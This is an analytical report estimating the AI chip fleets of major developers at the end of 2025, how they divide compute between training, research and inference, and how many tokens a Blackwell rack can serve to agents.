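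About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs. Multiplying the average of about 865 by Anthropic's 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the median estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Anthropic's spending suggests a fleet smaller than 1.4 gigawatts. Its cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 gigawatts would be 74% of OpenAI's power. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs. The data centres give some support to the larger figure. Amazon's data centre in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 for Anthropic, and another in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably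 served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total near 1 million H100e is plausible even without OpenAI's estimate.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval. Colossus 1, in Memphis, held 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or 276,000 H100e, and the first phase of Colossus 2 held 110,000 Blackwells, or 278,000 H100e. Rented chips probably added 30,000 to 120,000 H100e. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was running by December. Epoch AI's documentation puts the chance of that at one in three. It gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 H100e and an upper limit of 787,000.

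For Google DeepMind the difficulty is the division of Google's own fleet. Of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned, about 3.4 million were probably operating. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research took up 35% of the half that went to Google Cloud and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million H100e.

Google gave only the division into halves, and did not say whether it was measuring power, money or computing speed. The 35% and 57% are largely guesswork. SemiAnalysis, for example, estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement, because the other half of the fleet also has to run Gemini for consumers, along with search, advertising and maps.

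The calculation for Meta is similar. The company owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which 1.7 million were probably operating. Epoch AI assigns 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's large models, and adds about 90,000 rented H100e. The 52% could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, a range Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". OpenAI very likely had more capacity than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but the estimates for DeepMind and Meta are very uncertain, and it is unclear whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI.

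### Models served through another company's cloud

A customer can also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock. These services run the models on chips the cloud company controls. The developer usually earns money from the services, but it may be unable to move the chips to research or to its own products.

Epoch AI follows each company's accounts when deciding whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the chips, so its 1.74 million H100e probably exclude them. Since a new agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue. Anthropic records all the revenue from cloud sales, pays for the chips and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue, so its 1.19 million H100e include them.

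Microsoft's chips might add 25% to OpenAI's fleet, or about 0.4 million H100e. In May 2026, Epoch AI treated 25% as a central estimate and 50% as the limit, but by September it considered 25% a high estimate.

Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025. The partners reportedly take about half of the gross margin on sales made through them. If that margin is 40 to 80%, their share is 20 to 40% of sales, so $360 million implies sales of $0.9 to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, and concludes that cloud-hosted models used roughly 10% of Anthropic's capacity, since most of its computing went to research and training.

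By the published median estimates, OpenAI's chip fleet was 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's. Adding 25% to OpenAI's fleet raises the ratio to 1.8, while removing 10% from Anthropic's instead raises it to 1.6. Azure's chips should be included when estimating how many agents could run on OpenAI's models, but not when estimating how much capacity OpenAI could redirect to its own agents.

### What share the developers use, and what the rest does

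OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 22% of the world's operating stock if 16 million H100e were running, and 30% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI puts their share at around 20 to 30%, and says that counting the chips cloud companies used to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might raise this by up to 5 percentage points.

With DeepMind and Meta, the five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of 16 million. The 12 million total assumes a longer installation delay, which also reduces the number of Google's and Meta's chips in operation. At the low end of Epoch AI's assumptions about those chips, the five have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million, rather than the 51% that 6.1 million would give. "Probably under half" therefore holds for both delays, though by a small margin for the longer one.

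Roughly 10 million H100e remain, assuming the shorter delay, and some of this capacity has a known owner and a partly known purpose. About 0.8 million H100e at Meta probably run or train recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that each user sees. Google has about 1.8 million outside DeepMind for its other products and for cloud customers, some of whom are AI developers already counted. Chinese companies held up to 1.8 million. Subtracting all of these leaves more than 5 million H100e with no published breakdown by use. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers, open-weight models, audio and image generation, biology and robotics as likely uses, but does not estimate how much capacity each one takes.

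A company's spending statements can leave the share of its chips used for recommender systems very uncertain. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business" rather than to generative AI, but core business includes both recommenders and spending unrelated to AI. Suppose that 70% of capital spending went to AI, and that core business received 51% of the total, including all the non-AI spending. Recommenders would then get 51 − 30 = 21% of capital spending, or 30% of the AI part. If core business received a larger share, recommenders could get far more than half of the AI part. Analysts speaking on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the year's new capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

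Some of this remaining capacity also runs agents. Anyone with enough chips can run an agent on an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), and smaller developers also sell agents. Much of the capacity is under long contracts, so another operator could get it only by buying out the current user.

### Colossus 1 changes hands

xAI built Colossus 1 to develop and run its own model, Grok. The first 100,000 Hopper chips were running by September 2024, and a second 100,000 by about February 2025. By May 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX and was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Elon Musk said that the company did not need all the capacity of the two sites, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

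That month Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into service. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The division of the world's chips between developers changed, although the total stock stayed the same. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 provided almost 45% of SpaceXAI's capacity, and its chips were equal to 23% of Anthropic's capacity. SpaceX was also expanding Colossus 2, and by mid-2026 the two sites held about 1.4 million H100e. That left SpaceXAI with up to 1.1 million, still more than it had used in December.

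The parties did not say how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic received, but Google's contract with SpaceX allows a guess. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwells, they equal about 280,000 H100e, at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $1.25 billion a month would buy 380,000 H100e, which is all of Colossus 1 and about 100,000 H100e of Colossus 2. If the older chips at Colossus 1 were cheaper, Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 would be larger. Anthropic also gained around 200,000 H100e at Amazon's Indiana site in the first half of 2026. Adding both amounts to the median estimate of its capacity in December gives nearly 1.8 million H100e by the summer, not counting any other new contracts.

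These prices vary too much for any single one to give a reliable estimate of a fleet from spending. Forlini reports that Anthropic's computing costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $22.4 billion a year. That would pay for 1.5 million H100e at $1.70 per H100e-hour, but fewer than 0.6 million at $4.50, which is half of what Anthropic probably had six months earlier. Most of its capacity must therefore have cost far less than SpaceX's.

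The agreement has since grown. An unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. If that is correct, Anthropic's share of the $14.6 billion of revenue reported in Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* was about $1.7 billion a month. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At Google's price, $3.1 billion a month would pay for more than 900,000 H100e.

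SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, nearly as much as OpenAI had nine months earlier. But it now earns its AI revenue mainly by renting out capacity rather than from its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Counting all 1.7 gigawatts as SpaceXAI's would therefore greatly overstate how many agents Grok could run. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google and Amazon only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

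## Dividing compute between training, research, inference and other work

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used them for much more than serving customers. Some developers have disclosed how they divide their compute spending, and reporters have seen figures for others. If a company pays about the same price for every H100e-hour, it divides its computing capacity in about the same proportions as its spending.

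### OpenAI's spending in 2024

In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computing. Epoch AI worked out how this was divided from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading its research costs over several years, so the $1 billion was only the part it charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed the costs were spread over two years, which makes research spending for 2024 $2 billion. Research and training then come to $5 billion, or 74% of the total, and inference to 26%. If the costs were spread over three years, inference would be 23%.

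These figures are approximate because the documents included projections for the last quarter. They are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion, since spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a gross margin of around 50%. They probably exclude the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on the final training runs of released models. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give a total cost of about $390 million. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, data generation, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

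Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) repeated the calculation for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
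| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the training of the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the $141 million still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside providers and leaves out computing on its own hardware.

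Companies that follow the leaders may need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax's share fits this idea and Z.ai's doesn't. The evidence that final runs take a minority of the money is much stronger, because this is true of companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35.

A single large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips for months, but a developer running many smaller experiments can move some of the chips to agents and continue the research. Most research spending seems to go to these smaller experiments.

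### Anthropic's spending in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. Anthropic reports its total spending on computing and infrastructure, and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running its model Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware combined these figures with its own estimate of the cost of free use.

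| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The customer figures are upper limits because cost of revenue can include expenses other than computing. Therefore, inference for all users, paying or not, accounted for at most 49% of the spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 34% a year later.

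The share of computing spending that went to serving customers fell even though revenue grew 14-fold. Total spending on computing grew 3.8-fold while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, and Anthropic earned far more from each dollar of computing. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so a lack of customers does not explain the fall. Anthropic could have served more people by doing less research, but it chose to keep most of its capacity for research and has not disclosed how it makes that choice.

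Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. About $5.0 billion of that quarter's spending went to computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts.

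Such price differences make spending a less reliable measure of how chips are divided. If short-term capacity costs twice as much per H100e-hour as other capacity, Anthropic spent half of its compute money on it but got only about a third of its capacity from it. If the company used these more expensive chips mainly to serve customers, inference's share of spending would overstate its share of chips.

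### The split at OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025. Research and training were projected to cost $9 billion, which leaves $7 billion, or 44%, for inference. If OpenAI's fleet at the end of the year was divided in the same proportion, about 760,000 H100e were used for inference and 980,000 for research and training.

The calculation is rough, mainly because it subtracts a projection from the reported $16 billion total and counts the whole difference as inference, including any spending on storage or other services. If OpenAI actually spent $11 billion on research and training, inference received 31% of the total, which corresponds to 540,000 H100e. If it spent $7 billion, inference received 56%, or 980,000 H100e.

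Two checks give the result some support. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts that show $34 billion of costs in 2025. Close to half of that, just under $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Some of those payments may not have been for computing, and OpenAI also rented chips elsewhere, so this shows only that $16 billion is plausible. The same accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, so inference at $7 billion would be 54% of revenue, close to the previous year's 49%.

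Another difficulty is that the split covers a whole year, while the figure for the fleet is for one day in December. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled during the year. If the company used most of the new chips for a large training project or a new product, the split in December could have been quite different from the year's average.

The share of compute used for inference also depends on whose chips are counted. If Microsoft's cloud added 25% to the fleet and used all of that extra capacity to serve OpenAI's models, about 1.2 million of 2.2 million H100e were running inference, or 55%.

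OpenAI's inference share rose from 26% to 44% in a year, while Anthropic's fell from at most 49% to at most 34%. The periods and definitions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they do not show developers moving steadily from training to inference.

### Why the two might cost about the same

When OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, developers trained a typical large model on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so training such a model used about as much compute as inference on 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that the similarity between the compute used for training and for a year of inference is not a coincidence.

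The argument assumes that a developer can often get the same quality of answer from a heavily trained model that does little work per task or a less trained model that does more. Let T be the compute used for training, i the inference compute per task, and N the number of tasks, so total compute is T + N × i. Suppose that performance stays the same as long as T^a × i^b stays the same, where a and b measure how strongly performance responds to training and inference compute. The combination that uses the least total compute follows in four steps.

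1. Raise T by a small amount, x per cent. T^a then rises by about a × x per cent.
2. To keep performance unchanged, i^b has to fall by the same percentage, so i can fall by (a/b) × x per cent.
3. Training now costs x per cent of T more, and inference costs (a/b) × x per cent of N × i less.
4. At the cheapest combination, the extra cost equals the saving. Otherwise the developer could save money by moving further in one direction. So T = (a/b) × (N × i).

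Spending on training and inference therefore divides in the ratio a to b, so the two are equal when a = b.

In an Epoch AI example with equal exponents, a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much compute for training, it can cut inference compute to a tenth with no change in quality. Its total then falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 10 + 10 = 20.

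The number of tasks, N, does not affect the ratio of training compute to total inference compute. If a = b and N grows a hundredfold, total compute is lowest when training and inference each use ten times as much as before, so inference compute per task falls to a tenth. More users make it worthwhile to train a model that needs less compute per task.

Evidence on the exponents comes from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated how far different techniques can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. As a rule of thumb, a technique reduces one by about a factor of ten and increases the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. In the table below, a range of 1 means a factor of ten and a range of 2 a factor of a hundred. The last column applies the formula to the average trade-off over each range.

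| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | Training share that minimises cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Removing unneeded weights (pruning) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Searching ahead in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Sampling many answers, when checking them is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Sampling many answers, when checking them is cheap | 3 | 6 | 67% |

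All five shares are between about one third and two thirds. One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if its exponent were also ten times as large, and none of these techniques has exponents that differ by nearly that much.

### Comparing the formula with observed spending

The split between training and inference depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs and $1.8 billion on inference, so final runs took 21% of the combined spending. If all research and training is counted, the share rises to 74%. The choice of definition therefore determines whether training or inference appears larger. Under the wider definition, the share was 56% for OpenAI in 2025 and at least 66% for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

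All these results fit Epoch AI's broad conclusion that neither kind of spending should be ten times the other, but this is a weak test because that conclusion allows a training share anywhere from 9% to 91%. The formula is a poor way to estimate the split at a particular company and can't replace spending data.

Timing may explain why developers usually spend more on research and training than on inference. They pay to develop a model before people use it, and their spending grows quickly. If a developer spends as much on research this year as on inference next year, and inference spending triples each year, it will spend three times as much on research as on inference in any given year. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and about $7 billion on inference in 2025. Research and training made up 42% of that combined total, much closer to half than their 74% share of 2024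 spending. But their share of 2025 spending was even closer to half, at 56%, so this comparison only weakly supports the timing explanation.

Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for current developers:

- The developer knows N in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is false in practice. Anthropic's computing costs per dollar of revenue fell by four fifths in little more than a year, which suggests that it did not predict demand closely.
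- The trade-off still has room on both sides. Once a developer has used every known way to make inference cheaper, more training no longer reduces the inference bill, and inference can grow without limit.
- Spending on research improves the model that users receive. Much of it supports later models, or ideas that fail.
- Operations cost the same in both uses. Memory speed limits decode, so an operation in inference often takes more chip time than one in training. The formula still works if T and i are amounts of money, but the exponents then depend on the hardware.

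Reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer, change both exponents. If a model makes better use of extra inference, b rises. Starting from a = b, doubling b would raise inference's share from 50% to 67%. But developers also give these models extra training, which improves results and raises a, and the formula does not show which effect is larger.

The computing used per request (i) rose sharply for some tasks. The consulting firm Deloitte repeats an estimate by Nvidia, which profits from demand for chips, that long reasoning can take more than 100 times the computing of a simple answer. Inference does not make up almost all spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, as it would if every request had come to need 100 times as much computing while the number of requests (N) and training stayed the same. Many requests still get short answers, models and chips have become more efficient,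 and developers have also spent far more on training.

### Inference inside training and research

Reinforcement learning, the main method for training reasoning models and agents, consists partly of inference. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a program with a bug, and the model tries to solve it many times. Another program scores the attempts, for example by running tests. The training software then changes the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely, and the process repeats. Generating the attempts is ordinary decode. An agent's attempts also include the tool calls and waiting that a customer's session would involve.

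As a result, reinforcement learning takes more chip time per operation than ordinary training. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If we take the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning uses two to seven times as much chip time as one in ordinary training. An estimate based only on the number of operations will therefore understate how many chips training occupies.

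Chips suited to serving agents can also do much of the computation for training them. A developer that increases its reinforcement learning needs more inference capacity, even though the cost appears under research.

Agents used inside a laboratory cause a similar problem. Anthropic counts its internal use of Claude, such as an agent writing code for its engineers, as research and development, but has not published the amount. If internal agents accounted for a tenth of the $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, they cost about $590 million to run, a quarter of the cost of serving paying customers.

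The same computing can count as inference for one company and as data generation for another. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Those exchanges would have run on Anthropic's chips and counted as use of its service, while giving MiniMax training data that required little of its own research computing.

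The estimated 760,000 H100e of inference capacity at OpenAI therefore covers only outside users, and the number of chips running agents of any kind could be higher. If a fifth of the research and training capacity was generating attempts or running internal agents, another 200,000 H100e were doing inference. Those chips were already in use, so they were not available to customers.

### The claim that inference is two-thirds of AI compute

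Deloitte predicted that inference would account for "roughly two-thirds of all compute" in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Its source is a World Economic Forum article dated 3 January 2025, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 must be forecasts. The article's author, Rodrigo Liang, heads SambaNova, which Deloitte lists as a maker of inference chips.

Deloitte does not say whether the share refers to chips, money or operations. It uses "compute" to mean computational workload, which suggests the share measures work done rather than hardware sold. Its market forecasts support that reading. Deloitte expected sales of inference-optimised chips to exceed $50 billion in 2026 and sales of the more expensive general-purpose AI chips to reach $200 billion or more. The specialised chips would then make up about a fifth of combined sales, so most inference would have to run on chips that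 can also train models.

Inference's share of compute can vary widely with the unit of measurement. Decoding, the stage of inference that generates output tokens, performs few operations per chip-hour, so inference could take two-thirds of chip-hours but a much smaller share of operations. Its share would be higher still if measured in requests, because training runs don't count as requests.

Two-thirds looks too high for inference's share of spending at the leading developers. Inference took about 44% at OpenAI in 2025 and at most 34% at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The claim could still be true of the world's chips as a whole. The five large developers used about 38% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, assuming the shorter installation delay. If 44% of their capacity ran inference, about 81% of the remaining stock would have to run inference for the overall share to reach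 two-thirds. That is possible, because other owners use many chips to rank advertisements and posts or to run models that somebody else trained, but no measurement confirms it.

If OpenAI used two-thirds of its fleet for inference, that would be 1.16 million H100e, about 50% more than the estimate based on its spending.

### Moving chips from one use to another

A breakdown of spending shows how a developer used its chips, but the number of extra agents it could run at short notice depends on how easily it can move chips from other work.

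The same hardware can often do different kinds of work. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and chooses the type of chip to suit the work. Its own software distributes the work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company manages all its capacity as one pool and assigns it where it is most productive.

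Networking requirements make it easier to move chips from training to inference than the reverse. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and most developers have kept all of them in one building or campus. A copy of a model that serves customers may need only a server or a rack, so an operator can run many copies on a training cluster. Inference servers scattered over several cities do not easily combine into a training cluster, although developers have begun to spread training over several sites. Some newer chips are harder to reassign because they are specialized. Deloitte describes a product for prefill that uses cheaper memory in place of HBM, which makes it a poor choice for most other work.

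A data centre's distance from its users matters less for agents than for chat. Deloitte expects some smaller inference centres to be near large cities, to shorten the delay before an answer. A delay of a fraction of a second is noticeable in conversation, but it adds little to an agent task that runs for an hour, unless the agent has to call distant tools thousands of times. A remote training site could therefore run long agent tasks quite well.

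Contracts limit how much computing capacity an AI company has more than how it divides that capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Leaving a rented chip idle would save little, so the company has good reason to use it for research when customers don't need it. To serve more customers in the short run, it has to take capacity from research or rent more on short-term contracts.

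In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for expensive short-term capacity, even though about two-thirds of its compute budget had recently gone to research and internal work. It evidently thought that the research was worth more than the extra cost of renting. Chips used for research are therefore not really spare capacity, even where they could run agents immediately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites come into service.

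One reason to keep chips on research is that models go out of date quickly. Models released between April and September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. A company that moved most of its research chips to inference could serve more customers for a while, but would soon be selling an outdated model. A smaller transfer would set research back less. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its research and training capacity, about 98,000 H100e, to inference at the end of 2025, its inference capacity would have risen by 13%.

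Demand also changes during the day. In April 2026 Anthropic said that growth in use had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a service needs 100,000 chips in the busiest hour and 70,000 on average. If its operator keeps enough chips for the peak, 30% of the chip-hours are available for other work. Reinforcement learning and data generation suit these hours because they can stop and continue later. Long agent tasks do too, if the customer is willing to wait until morning. But this spare capacity isn't available at the peak, so a service can have no room for more users then even if its average use is well below capacity.

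A sudden halt in training is a good test of how readily chips can be moved to other work. OpenAI had two in 2026, both connected with concerns about the safety of its models. In August it said that it had paused one type of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it also delayed its largest planned run. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and inference in which those models used tools. It is unclear whether either pause freed chips for customers. OpenAI could have used the chips for research that the pauses did not cover, or left them idle. Higher usage limits or faster responses during those weeks would suggest that chips were moved to serving customers, although newly installed chips could have the same effect.

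## Measuring how much agent work a chip can serve

The two main ways to find out how many agents a chip can serve are to calculate its output from its specifications and to replay recorded agent sessions on real machines, adding sessions until the service becomes too slow. A calculation can cover untested chips, but it tends to leave out delays that a replay includes.

### Calculating the output of one rack

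Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The calculation starts with one rack of 72 GB200 chips, linked closely enough to run one copy of the model together.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed at 4-bit precision | 720 petaFLOP/s (720 × 10^15 operations a second) |
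| High-bandwidth memory | 13.4 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 terabytes a second |
| Model weights | 1 trillion, at half a byte each: 500 gigabytes |
| Weights used for any one token | 32 billion |
| KV cache | About 35 kilobytes per token |
| Each request | 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 of output |

The rack needs time to do the arithmetic and time to move data in and out of memory. It can do both at once, for example by loading the weights of the next layer while it computes the current one, so the longer of the two determines how long a stage takes:

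time = max(compute time, memory time)

Let B be the batch size, the number of users the rack serves together. The compute time for prefill is

input tokens × B × (2 × weights used ÷ 4-bit speed + attention operations ÷ 8-bit speed).

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each weight is used in per token. Attention is the step that relates each token to the ones before it. It takes 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers operations per token, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of the vectors that each attention head compares and combines. The weights alone take 8,000 × 64 billion ÷ (720 × 10^15) seconds, or 0.71 milliseconds, per user, and attention raises the total to about 1 millisecond.

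Memory is much less of a constraint in prefill. The rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, and writes 280 megabytes of KV cache per user, which takes 0.0005 milliseconds. So with more than one user, arithmetic limits prefill.

In decode, the rack has to read all the weights again for every new token, along with each user's whole KV cache. The context grows from 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, so the average cache is about 0.30 gigabytes. For 1,000 output tokens, the memory time is

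1,000 × (500 GB + B × 0.30 GB) ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 868 + 0.5B milliseconds.

Epoch AI gives the compute time for decode as 0.3B milliseconds in its derivation and 0.5B milliseconds in its sum of the stages, where B is the batch size. With either figure, memory limits decode at any realistic batch size.

While the rack waits for memory in decode, it can use its idle arithmetic units to prefill the next users' requests, a technique called chunked prefill. The total time is then the larger of all the compute time and all the memory time. With 0.5B for decode, that is

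max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds,

and the rack's output is 1,000 × B tokens divided by this time. With 100 users the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second, and with 400 it produces 374,000, because more users share each reading of the weights. The two times are equal at B = 869, when the output is 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond about 870 users, extra users make everyone's answer slower without increasing the total.

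With 0.3B, the limit is about 1,090 users and 770,000 tokens a second. The prefill figures suggest that this estimate is closer to the truth. In one user's prefill, each of 8,000 tokens attends to an average of 4,000 others, and attention takes about 0.3 milliseconds for these 32 million pairs. Decode involves only 1,000 × 8,500 = 8.5 million pairs, but each takes three to four times as many operations because Kimi computes directly on its compressed KV cache. Attention in decode should therefore take 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds and the weights another 0.09, which puts the limit at roughly 1,000 users.

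Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so that reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size and multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. The technique helps only while memory is the limit, so the rack reaches its maximum output with fewer users. With this technique and an allowance for attention work that does not overlap neatly, Epoch AI puts the rack's ideal output at 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another. These differences are small compared with the correction for real hardware.

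### Correcting for real hardware

With 870 users, the ideal rack would give each user 1,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 770 tokens a second. Commercial services are far slower. In Epoch AI's spot checks, GPT-5.5 delivered 30 to 35 tokens a second and Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered 50 to 60.

To correct the formulas, Epoch AI compared them with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The runs come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public database of inference tests. The formulas fit the runs best with a rack reaching 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and 30% of its peak memory bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% is low partly because it also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data, which the formulas omit.

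Before the correction, the formulas overestimated speed in these runs by a factor of five on average, though by less in runs with high output. For a full rack, the correction lowers the estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. Multiplying 640,000 by 65% gives a similar figure, 416,000, as expected if arithmetic is the limit. But the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest runs of the Kimi models used much less hardware than a full rack.

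Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025, if it sold all these chips in racks of 72. At 400,000 tokens a second each, the GB200 racks would produce 10.8 billion tokens a second. If a GB300 rack produces 1 to 1.5 times as many, in line with its 4-bit speed, the GB300 racks would add 8 to 13 billion. Epoch AI's total is 20 billion if every user receives at least 35 tokens a second. The figures in the last two columns of the table come from dividing and multiplying Epoch AI's totals.

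| Input per request | Output, all racks | Output per rack | Input read, all racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens/s | 420,000 tokens/s | 160 billion tokens/s |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens/s | 125,000 tokens/s | 150 billion tokens/s |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion tokens/s | 10,000 tokens/s | 64 billion tokens/s |

These racks accounted for about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and some were not yet installed. The middle row is close to the average request from a coding agent, and the last row represents a long session.

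Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, while the input grows 16-fold. Between 8,000 and 25,000 tokens, the racks process almost the same amount of text per second, but each answer requires them to process three times as much. At 128,000 tokens, they also process text more slowly. The arithmetic for the weights grows in proportion to the input, but attention grows with its square, because doubling the input doubles both the number of tokens and the number of earlier tokens each one is compared with. For an input of 128,000 tokens, the weights take 11 milliseconds per user and attention takes about 0.3 × 16² = 77 milliseconds.

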